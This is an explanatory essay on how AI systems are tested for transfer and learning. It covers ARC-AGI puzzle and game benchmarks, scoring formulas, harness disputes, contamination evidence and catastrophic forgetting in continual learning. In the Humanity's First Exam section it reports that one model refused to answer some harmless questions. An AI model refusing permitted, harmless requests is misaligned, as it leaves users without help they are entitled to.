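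Program search is the oldest of these approaches. The software generates candidate programs, runs them on the example inputs and keeps those that reproduce every example output. In 2020 this was mostly brute force. The winning entry solved only 20% of the private puzzles, but all the entries together solved 49%, which is why ARC Prize later removed so many puzzles. More recent systems have a language model write the programs, in Python or plain English, and revise the ones that come close. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used purely symbolic software, with no neural network, to reach 13.33% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2 at $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with NVARC's system, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

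Test-time training adjusts a model's weights, which normally stay fixed in use, by training the model briefly on a puzzle's own example pairs before it answers. Because each puzzle has only a few pairs, the software makes more by rotating the grids, reflecting them or swapping colours. *arc tiny transformer models* reports results for this method on ARC-AGI-1 with a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. The model solved 9% of the public evaluation puzzles directly. With test-time training and 128 candidate answers from altered versions of each puzzle, it reached 47.75%. That figure also allows two guesses per puzzle, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to training.

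In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, the blogger mvakde reports a similar result from a small transformer trained from scratch. It solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles after an hour and a half on one graphics card, and training and answering together cost 67 cents. The model learned from the example pairs of all the puzzles together, without seeing the test answers. When mvakde trained it on each puzzle separately, the score dropped to 20%, so much of its success depended on what the puzzles have in common. The model scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

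This experiment controls unusually well for contamination because the model was not trained on internet data. But the evaluation puzzles were public, so mvakde already knew them and could try different designs and keep whichever scored best. mvakde also says that every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles appears in the training puzzles. The result therefore shows that near transfer can be achieved cheaply. Faisal reports that a larger 2026 model based on the same idea, with 76 million parameters and trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard.

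Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, which lets them guess a rule, check it against the examples and guess again. This can be very expensive. OpenAI's o3 preview scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $200 per puzzle, and 88% at $20,000. Poetiq's harness added rounds of checking and revision around Gemini 3 Pro, which raised its score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and its cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. But more working isn't always useful. On one puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and the Deep Think version used 138,000.

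The strongest systems mix these methods. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on an open-weight language model from the Qwen series. Several agents independently write and test programs for a puzzle, and a further stage inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, running within twelve hours on four graphics cards without internet access. Frieder attributes this score to many complementary design and training choices rather than any single component.

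All of these methods benefit from being able to check a rule against an ARC puzzle's examples. A wrong rule will usually fail on at least one of them, so the system can discard it before answering. A manager who tries a new way of running meetings has no such check. *ARC Prize 2025* names verifiable feedback, such as the puzzle examples provide, as one of two conditions for reliable automation with current methods. The other is enough relevant knowledge in the model's training.

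### ARC colours in Gemini 3's reasoning

A model's relevant knowledge may come partly from a lot of practice on ARC itself. When ARC Prize (2025) tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it supplied the grids as lists of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. The model's written reasoning still included "Target is Green (3)" and matched 6 with magenta, the same colours that ARC assigns to those numbers.

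A lucky guess is very unlikely, so this is strong evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC material. It is not evidence that the model had seen the hidden puzzles or their answers, because it could have learned the colour scheme from any of the puzzles, solution programs and discussions of ARC that are all over the web. ARC Prize believes that training on this material raised scores, but could not measure by how much or tell whether Google had included it on purpose.

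According to ARC Prize, a model can "overfit" even to a hidden test if the hidden puzzles are too similar to public ones. ARC Prize matched its public and hidden evaluation sets closely in difficulty so that a score on one would predict a score on the other. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but it also makes the public set better preparation for the hidden one. NVARC, the 2025 winner, relied heavily on synthetic puzzles.

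mvakde goes further and argues that language models have learned to solve ARC puzzles instead of learning to reason abstractly, and that recent gains mostly reflect the amount of synthetic ARC data in the later stages of training. The collapse between the first set and the second fits this view. But companies don't disclose how much such data they use, and better general reasoning would also have raised the scores, so the argument is plausible rather than established.

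Fields Model's 91.25% is better protected against prior exposure to the puzzles than any commercial model's score, because the system ran offline on private puzzles. Chen and the system are very unlikely to have seen the individual puzzles, but Chen could develop the system on more than a thousand public puzzles in the same format. The result is therefore good evidence of near transfer, at a level well above the average participant's, but much weaker evidence of far transfer. ARC-AGI-3 departs further from the familiar format by replacing the grids with interactive games.

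### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests transfer by making small changes to questions that most people find easy. It contains 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but keep the same logic. One question shows some coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them.

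Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five recent models had failed it in four tries and at least three of four people had solved it. They kept a variant only if some model had failed it at least once. This selection favours people, so the exam can't measure how often models fail easy questions in general, but it can test whether a model that answers a question correctly once will do so again on the same question and close variants of it.

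They ran 18 models six times on each question, without tools. The usual score is the share of single tries that are correct. The stricter one estimates the chance of getting a whole family right four times over, which takes 16 correct answers. If a model answers a question correctly in c of its six runs, the chance that four runs drawn from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family's score. Suppose a model makes one mistake in its 24 runs on a family. Its single-try score is 23/24, or 96%. For the question with the mistake, the formula gives 5/15, so the family's score is only 33%.

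The five best models got 96% to 98% on single tries and averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. GPT-6.2 Astra fell least, from 97.8% to 92.4%. Claude Fable 5.2 went from 93.4% to 73.7%, and Claude Opus 5.5 from 91.2% to 63.0%, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions. There is no human figure for the strict measure because each person answered each original only once. People got 90.8% of the final originals right, slightly below the single-try scores of the twelve best models.

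Most of the evidence suggests that these drops come from difficulties with individual questions rather than a failure to transfer from one version of a question to the next. Models found the originals and the variants about equally hard. When a model missed a family, it usually failed just one of the four questions, and models from different companies often failed the same one. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong and had little trouble with the other three questions. Something about that variant seems to have caused the errors, though Kelly and colleagues had checked it for ambiguity.

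The originals were also newly written, so comparing them with their variants can't reveal reliance on memorized answers. The model's mistakes are better evidence of it. In only 8% of wrong answers, the model either accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle whose details Kelly and colleagues had changed, as in the river-crossing example.

Vision accounts for far more of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 classify them, and it attributed 73% to errors in visual perception, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects. Fable was one of the models tested, but a second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, attributed 72% to the same cause. People showed nearly the opposite pattern. On a larger pool of candidate questions, they were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and rule-following (76%), while the models averaged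 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics in the final exam. Models also showed consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions chosen to be easy for people.

Extra reasoning does little to fix misread pictures. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's effort setting from low to high, its strict score rose by 42.4 points on mathematics and rule-following but by only 3.1 on vision. If a model miscounts the mugs, careful reasoning will still start from the wrong number. Testers who use pictures to measure transfer need to check that the model has read the picture correctly before they attribute a wrong answer to the problem's novelty.

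## Working out the rules of an unfamiliar environment

A person who opens an unfamiliar program or starts a new job has to gather evidence about how things work by trying things and watching what happens. ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test this kind of learning. It consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. In the ARC grid puzzles, by contrast, the example pairs give the solver all the evidence from the start.

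### What interaction adds to a puzzle

The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities the games require: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. An invented game can illustrate them. Its screen shows a red square, some walls, a yellow outline in one corner and a blue bar along the top.

Exploration means choosing actions for what they will reveal. The player presses a key, and the red square slides upwards until it hits a wall while the blue bar gets shorter. Modelling means turning these observations into rules that predict what will happen next. The rules here might be that each key slides the square until it hits a wall, and that each slide uses up some of the bar. Goal-setting means working out what to aim for. The yellow outline has the same shape as the square, so perhaps the square belongs inside it. Planning and execution means finding a series of slides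 that gets the square into the outline before the bar runs out, and changing the plan if something unexpected happens.

A static puzzle mainly tests modelling, whereas in a game a mistake in one ability also leads to mistakes in the others. A player who has guessed the wrong goal will explore the wrong part of the screen, and a player who has inferred a wrong rule will make plans that fail for no obvious reason.

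It is also harder to know when a rule is right, because there are no worked examples to test it against. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) points out that there is generally no complete check for an environment that is unknown at the start. A rule can fit every move so far and still be wrong about an object the player hasn't touched. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes a system that builds a model of each game and tests it against past play, and acknowledges that passing this test guarantees nothing about objects the system never visited.

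### The games and the people who tried them

At each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, or a short series of such grids if something on the screen is moving. The player then takes one action. The available actions vary by game and can include up to five keys, an undo command and a click on any cell. Nothing happens between turns, so reaction speed doesn't matter.

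*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes one of the public games, FT09. The screen shows coloured tiles, some with small patterns on them. The patterns specify which neighbouring tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. Nobody tells the player these rules, or even to click on the tiles.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial, easy enough that a player may win it by luck. Later levels combine what the earlier ones taught, so a player who got through level 2 without understanding why will probably get stuck later. The designers limited the games to core knowledge and left out letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go".

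They also had a test for whether two games were different enough. If a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. This test is a practical counterpart to the algorithmic complexity in Chollet's formula, because it estimates how much of one solution is already present in another.

ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Participants got no instructions and one attempt at each game. ARC Prize prompted them to stop after 20 minutes and ended the attempt at 30. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them finished every level. The median successful attempt took 8.1 minutes.

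As with ARC-AGI-2, the claim that humans score 100% is therefore true only of the group. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for commercial models and 55 fully private ones for the offline contest. Unlike the hidden puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics.

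A score on the public games is therefore a poor predictor of a score on the hidden ones. To show this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human solutions.

### Relative Human Action Efficiency

The scoring rule compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people needed. For each level the agent completes, the score is

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

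where a is the agent's number of actions and h is the human baseline. To find h, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed the level by how many actions they took and picks the one in the middle, or the slower of the middle two. If four or five people finished, that is the third-best. A level the agent doesn't complete scores zero.

If the human baseline is 20 actions and the agent needs 40, the ratio is 20/40, or 50%. Squaring it lowers the agent's score for that level to 25%. ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as the baseline, and a level completed at that limit scores 1/25, or 4%.

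The level scores then combine into a score for the game. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. For a game with n levels, of which the agent has completed the first k, the score is the smaller of two quantities:

(1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

(1×S₁ + 2×S₂ + … + n×Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

The benchmark score is the average over all the games. The paper sets n at five, although it also gives six as the minimum number of levels. With five levels, the weights add up to 15. An agent that matches the baseline on levels 1 to 4 but takes 40 actions on level 5, where the baseline is 20, scores (10 + 5 × 0.25) / 15, or 75%. If level 1 is the slow one instead, the agent scores 95%.

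Two agents can get similar totals even if only one has worked out all the rules, so the total does not show why an agent lost points. An agent that wins every game but always takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, while one that plays at human pace but gets stuck after two of five levels scores 20%.

An agent that uses fewer actions than the baseline earns a bonus, which can make up for a slow level in the same game. The size of the bonus is unclear because the paper's formula caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, for a maximum of 132%, while its text gives a maximum of 115%. If an agent earns the full bonus on levels 1 to 4 but needs 40 actions on level 5, where the baseline is 20, it scores 96.5% by the formula and 85% by the text. In either case, the first quantity above prevents the bonus from making up for unfinished levels.

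The rule rewards an agent for reaching the later levels and for thinking before it acts. Reasoning and internal tool calls don't count against the score, however long they take or however much they cost. The rule does penalize trial and error, and the contest ARC Prize held before the launch shows why the designers wanted this. The winner, StochasticGoose, used a neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, then tried those actions. It scored 12.58%. Its creator, Dries Smit, explained to the podcaster Tim Scarfe why the approach did far worse once the organizers began to score action efficiency.

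An agent also loses points for the moves it spends confirming a rule before relying on it, even though checking would be sensible in many real settings.

### From below 1% to above 80%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best AI systems could hardly play its games, though the published scores differ. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives frontier AI a score of 0.26%. The April version of the technical paper lists 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.40% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.20% for GPT-5.4 and 0.10% for Grok 4.20. BestHub's *Humans Achieve 100% While Top AI Models Score Below 0.4% on ARC‑AGI‑3* lists 0.26% for the OpenAI model, 0.25% for Opus and 0.37% for Gemini, with a formula that caps each level's score at 100% instead of allowing a bonus.

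The 0.26% in the announcement was therefore probably the OpenAI model's score under an earlier version of the rule. The new cap can't explain all the differences, because it could raise a score by at most a third and could never lower one, but Opus's score doubled and OpenAI's fell. ARC Prize may also have changed the baseline or repeated the runs. The differences are tiny. With five levels per game, completing one tutorial level at human pace adds 0.12 percentage points to the total over 55 games, so even a score of 0.50% equals only about four tutorial levels.

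The scores below are for the semi-private games. The Standard harness is ARC Prize's own minimal setup, used the same way for every company's models. The Provider Adapter, which ARC Prize introduced with GPT-6 Astra in September, uses features of the model company's own service to preserve more of the model's earlier work.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
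| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The latest Standard scores come from Faisal. ARC Prize's *Results* doesn't name the harness used for Fable 5.2's other score, but it was presumably the adapter, since Fable's Standard score is much lower.

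The Standard harness has also changed slightly. When ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5%, it reworded the standard instructions to invite the model to carry notes forward, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The new wording may account for some of the improvement on the earliest scores, but it is unlikely to explain much of a rise from below 1% to 81%.

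ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's jump to stronger logical reasoning, which helped it explore and plan. Another possible explanation is that developers trained models on many similar games, a risk the technical paper warns about. Such practice is less useful on the hidden games because their mechanics are different, but an agent could still learn general habits for this type of game, such as trying each key once at the start.

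Many recent models still do badly on ARC-AGI-3. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored only slightly higher on ARC-AGI-2, at 83.9%, but reached 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3. Models that are good at inferring rules from given examples are evidently not always good at finding them through play, although differences in harness could account for part of the gap.

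The September figures caused some confusion. OpenAI announced at launch that Astra "saturates" the benchmark with 99.9%, and news coverage widely compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses. With the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. Constantin also reported that OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after the launch. However, ARC Prize itself ran the tests that produced Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% scores.

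### What each harness lets a model keep

In a game that takes a hundred moves, the harness sends the model a hundred separate requests. At move 60, the model can use information from the first 59 moves only if the harness has kept it.

OpenAI examined this in July because it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. Before each move, the model reasons privately, then replies with an action and sometimes a brief note. The official harness kept the replies but discarded the reasoning, so the model had to interpret the game again every turn from a list of its moves and notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the history exceeded 175,000 characters, which is enough for only about 42 grids of 4,096 cells at one character per cell.

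OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, compaction, condenses a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. According to OpenAI, it also spent less time on each move and followed more coherent strategies. The company published only the combined effect, so it is unclear how much each setting contributed, and it had an obvious interest in a high score.

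ARC Prize later confirmed that memory matters a great deal when it tested Astra on the semi-private games. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that the Standard harness carries forward the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form the tester cannot read, and uses compaction.

| Astra's effort setting | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
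|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%, and at high effort, they are 54.8% and 99.9%. The harness accounts for a difference of at least 35 points at both settings.

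More reasoning effort helps Astra a lot under the Standard harness but makes almost no difference with the adapter. Constantin notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". Much of the extra reasoning under the Standard harness probably goes into reconstructing what Astra had already worked out on earlier turns, whereas with the adapter those conclusions are still available. The costs fit this explanation. Maximum effort was the cheapest Standard setting because Astra finished in fewer moves. On the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and was about 3.7 times as fast.

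### Harnesses that also supply a strategy

Some harnesses provide instructions for approaching the games as well as memory. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes one that instructs the agent to write a program simulating the game. One part of the program reduces each grid to the few facts that matter, such as where the player's piece is. Another predicts how an action will change those facts. After each turn, the agent compares the prediction with what happened and corrects the program if they differ. Once the agent judges the program accurate enough, it can try long sequences of moves in the simulation without using turns in the real game, and then play only the best sequence.

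With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games. It had scored 13.3% on the same games with ARC Prize's harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. GPT-5.5 scored 50.2% on the public games with NVIDIA's harness, but had scored only 0.4% in ARC Prize's official test.

These gains are impressive, but the people who built the harness had already worked out a good general strategy for such games and given it to the model. They could also study the public games. ARC Prize doesn't verify results of this kind on the public set, according to its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

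An earlier experiment shows that a strategy can help in one unfamiliar game but not in another. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University, who had access to only three public games, built a harness that let the model run Python code to search the history of its own moves. ARC Prize then tried the harness on public games the researchers had not seen. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one of these games, but on another it scored 0% both with and without the harness.

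The first result shows that the model could read the grids and reason well enough to win, given the right support. ARC Prize also concluded that specially built harnesses are a poor way to measure progress towards AGI, because their gains don't reliably extend to new games. That conclusion rests on only two games, and the idea behind the Duke harness has since done well. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox, one of the harness's creators, and co-authors won first place in the 2026 contest's paper track with an approach that gives a model a complete record of its observations and actions and lets it search that record with code.

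The contest tests such methods on hidden games. Entries run offline, so they can't use the strongest commercial models. Tufa Labs won with a score of 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. In June the same team had won an interim prize with "The Duck", a small open model that plays by writing and running Python, according to ARC Prize.

Frieder's entry scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, which is based on hidden games, in a nine-hour run on a single graphics card. The agent tests guesses about a game with short batches of actions. It then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code to files, which remain available when its context window fills up. The system doesn't train its weights on the test games, so whatever it learns about them is in its context window or those files.

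Frieder's score is higher than Astra's in the Standard harness, but that doesn't show that the underlying open model is better at learning new games, because the games were different and Frieder had built the whole system for this type of task. The result does show that an agent can learn a good deal about a new environment by keeping well-organized notes, without any change to its weights during play.

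### Whether to test every model the same way

ARC Prize uses a uniform harness mainly because it wants to measure the AI system rather than the ingenuity of the people who prepared it for the test. Its human participants started without training, strategies or external tools, and it argues that a system with general intelligence should not need special help with each new type of task either. Giving every model the same plain setup also makes it easier to compare companies and see where a model goes wrong. When OpenAI published its July result, ARC Prize defended the official scores on grounds of fair comparison, according to the news site The Decoder.

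OpenAI replies that no test measures a model in isolation. It trained its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and customers use them that way, so a harness that deletes this reasoning tests the models under conditions that are rare in practice. The plain setup may also favor some companies over others, since some models will depend more than others on what it leaves out.

The comparison with people also supports OpenAI's position. Under the Standard harness, the model loses whatever it didn't write down. The human baseline doesn't include this handicap, since a participant at move 60 can still remember why she made move 59.

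The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of help. Keeping a model's own reasoning preserves what the model found out about the game for itself, while instructions to build a simulator or to try certain kinds of move first add ideas that people worked out. Astra's score with the Provider Adapter is therefore mostly evidence about Astra, and it is the better estimate of what the model can do in ordinary use. The 85.1% score in NVIDIA's harness is evidence about a model and the harness's human designers together. The technical paper predicted that general ideas from harnesses would end up inside the companies' own systems, as step-by-step reasoning already had.

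The Standard score is still informative because it shows how well a model decides what to write down. This seems to be a different skill from playing with full memory, since Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the Standard harness but is slightly behind with the adapter. Taking good notes could be the more useful skill for an agent that must hand over unfinished work to a colleague or another agent. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, which is sensible as long as people who quote the scores keep the labels.

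### Astra's notes and the human comparison

ARC Prize found that Astra tended to turn an unfamiliar game into a compact set of symbols. It wrote the game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the situation. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a post in which ARC Prize gave an example from a game with a central hub and moving parts of different lengths. Astra's note began "L8: hub q2 (8↓)" and recorded the level, the hub's orientation and the lengths of the parts. Astra also noted which control performed which operation.

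A note like this takes a tiny fraction of the space of a full grid and leaves out everything that doesn't affect the next move. The rules also let the model work out the result of a move without making it, which is what the scoring rewards. Another model had done something similar before Astra. The Decoder reported in July that Opus 5 had translated games into algebraic notation and formulated equations for reflections, which ARC Prize's researchers had not seen a model do before.

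Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of claims about language models, has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. He regards Astra's notes as a vindication, but says the key question is how robust the ability is. When the adapter also preserves the private reasoning, it is hard to tell how much the notes contribute. Under the Standard harness they must matter a great deal, because little else is kept from one move to the next. A tester could learn more by altering a note and checking whether the model's play changes accordingly.

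With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. This is a strong result, particularly because the median covers only people who completed the level, who may have been a small and unusually able group on the hardest levels. If only two or three people completed a level, though, their median is unreliable. The comparison also covers only actions. Astra's cheapest near-perfect score cost about $315 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 to $140 per session to attempt about nine games, or roughly $13 to $16 per game, plus $5 for each game they solved. Astra therefore cost about 15 to 25 times as much per game as the human testers.

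### What a perfect score leaves untested

ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this when Astra came close to one. It described the benchmark as tightly bounded, with fixed mechanics and goals. In these games, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a player who sees a door open once when she presses a key can rely on that result in the same situation. A shop owner who sees sales rise on the day of a discount has to repeat the experiment and allow for chance, because the discount may not have caused the rise. *OPINE-World* states that its method would need significant extensions to handle randomness or continuously varying quantities.

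The games' visual simplicity also helps. *VISTA* (2026) argues that writing an explicit program for an environment may become harder as scenes become more complex. A grid with 16 colours is easier to reduce to a few symbols than a kitchen or a building site.

The games test only the easier part of goal-setting. A designer chose the win condition for every level, and the game confirms when the player has met it. The player has to discover the goal but never has to decide whether it is worth pursuing or choose between conflicting goals. Marcus expects models to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world and to do best where results are easy to check. ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, which Faisal describes as a test of whether AI can create new ideas as well as apply known ones.

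ARC-AGI-3 is also a weak test of sustained autonomy, since most people who solve a game need less than ten minutes. It tests learning only within each game. The Standard harness keeps a model's notes until the game ends, and the score does not reflect whether playing one game makes the model better at the next.

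## Learning that lasts beyond one task

Continual learning, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test, means gaining new skills over time and keeping them without losing old ones. For example, an employee who works out that a warehouse scanner needs two presses will still know it months later. Whether an AI agent retains the same information depends on where it stored it.

### Context, notes and weights

The context window is the easiest place to store new information, but it holds that information only until the session ends or the window fills up. Storing the model's internal representation of every token also takes a lot of memory. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel gives a figure of 320 kilobytes per token for Meta's Llama 3 70B. A million tokens would therefore need about 320 gigabytes. Models also tend to perform worse when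 the context gets very long.

Notes last as long as someone keeps the files, and storing them costs almost nothing, but reading them takes up part of the model's context window. Notes fail when they leave out something important, go out of date or stay unread. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), deployed agents keep repeating errors and struggle with conflicting or outdated information.

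Weights keep what a model has learned until further training changes them, and they take up no room in the context window. They are also compact. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B has only 0.075 bits of weights per token of training data, about a 35-millionth of what it stores for each token in context. But training usually needs many examples, and people can't open the weights and correct a wrong entry as they could in a file. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, reports computer scientist Yejin Choi's point that safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning after release.

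### Catastrophic forgetting

Training on new material can also destroy old skills. A neural network uses many of the same weights for different tasks. If it has learned task A, training it on task B adjusts those shared weights to reduce errors on B, even if errors on A increase. Researchers described the resulting collapse in performance in 1989 and named it catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting.

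Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, demonstrated this with handwritten digits. They created 20 tasks, each with the digits rotated to a different angle, and trained a small network on one task after another. With five passes through each task's examples, the network's final accuracy across all the tasks was 43%. The same kind of network reached 89% when the examples from all the tasks were shuffled together, so it had enough capacity for all 20, and the lower accuracy came from learning them in sequence. With only one pass per task, final accuracy was 53%, so training longer on each task made the final result worse.

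To fix this, they stored a few examples from each old task. Before every change to the weights, the software checked whether the change would increase errors on the stored examples. If so, it made the closest change that wouldn't. This brought accuracy back to 89% with five passes.

AI companies use simpler precautions, such as mixing old training data with the new, or freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Transformer compares LoRA to putting a sticky note in a cookbook, which works for adjusting a recipe but not for producing a motorcycle repair manual.

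Researchers disagree about how hard the problem is. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with a method he and Khurram Javed have worked on. Sequoia is an investment firm, and Sutton and Javed have founded a company to build systems that keep learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that one much-praised Google method probably just makes models forget a little less. He also thinks a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data and work out what problem it is solving, abilities that a cure for forgetting wouldn't provide.

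### Backward and forward transfer

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also defined two measures that researchers can use to compare such methods. Suppose a system learns T tasks in order. Let R(i, j) be its score on task j just after it finishes learning task i, and let b(j) be the score of an untrained system on task j. Then

backward transfer = average of R(T, i) − R(i, i), over every task except the last

forward transfer = average of R(i − 1, i) − b(i), over every task except the first

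Backward transfer measures how much later learning changes the scores on earlier tasks. A large negative value is called catastrophic forgetting. Forward transfer measures how much earlier learning helps on a task before the system has trained on it.

For example, a system scores 80 on task A after learning it, but only 65 after then learning task B. Its backward transfer is 65 − 80 = −15, which means that learning B reduced its skill at A. After learning A but before training on B, it scored 30 on B, while an untrained system scores 20. Its forward transfer is 30 − 20 = +10, which means that learning A gave it a head start on B.

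These measures can mislead when reported without the scores themselves. A system that learns nothing has nothing to forget, so its backward transfer is zero. In the digit experiment, giving each task its own small network prevented forgetting almost completely, but average accuracy was only 67%. Forward transfer also misses some of the benefit of earlier learning, because it measures only the starting score. A system might start task B at 20, like a novice, but then master it with half as many examples. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggest testing more often during training to get a full learning curve.

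The untrained baseline makes little sense for a commercial language model, since a model with random weights would score near zero on almost anything. Testers can instead compare an agent with and without its memory.

### Patel's argument from the video editor

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that the lack of continual learning is a major reason companies find it hard to get humanlike work out of language models. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy up transcripts, pick clips and help write essays, and he rated the models 5 out of 10 at these tasks. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing many small things about what he and his audience liked. A model might start out better than the average person, but after six months it would not have improved at his particular job.

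Users can write better instructions, but Patel doubts that this can replace practice. He imagines a music teacher who lets a student try the saxophone once, sends her away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. None of the students would learn to play this way, however much the teacher improved the notes.

Patel accepts that models learn within a session. When he rewrote an essay's bad paragraphs and showed the model his versions, its later suggestions improved, but what it had learned was lost when the session ended. Compaction, which condenses a session into a summary, didn't solve the problem. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, would sometimes undo an optimization that he and the agent had worked hard on because the summary left out the reason for it.

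He concluded that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear. He gave a 50% chance that by 2032 an AI would be able to learn white-collar work on the job as well as a person. The evidence was one person's experience with 2025 models, on tasks where success depends heavily on taste, but the argument doesn't require models to be bad at the work when they start.

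The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that some fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would probably handle Patel's podcast tasks, and that companies just hadn't made this easy to use. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. He argues that an AI could do the same, though it is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each attempt. He considers these differences of degree, and thinks some other weakness limits AI first on most useful tasks. Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the AI 2027 scenario, expected continual learning by the end of 2028, because AI systems that automate AI research would speed up the discovery of methods for it.

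### Long contexts as on-the-job training

Another reply is that models don't need to update their weights. If an employee takes six months to become useful, perhaps a model could hold those six months of experience in its context window. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Transformer, expects that scaling up today's systems further will give something "indistinguishable from how humans do it". Zvi Mowshowitz makes the weaker claim that models could transform the economy without continual learning.

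As a rough estimate, an employee who reads and thinks the equivalent of 40,000 tokens a day would get through 5 million tokens in 125 working days. The largest context windows in early 2026 held 1 to 2 million. At Llama 3's rate of memory use per token, holding 5 million tokens in context would take 1.6 terabytes of memory for each AI employee. That is expensive but not absurd, and researchers are working on ways to store contexts more compactly.

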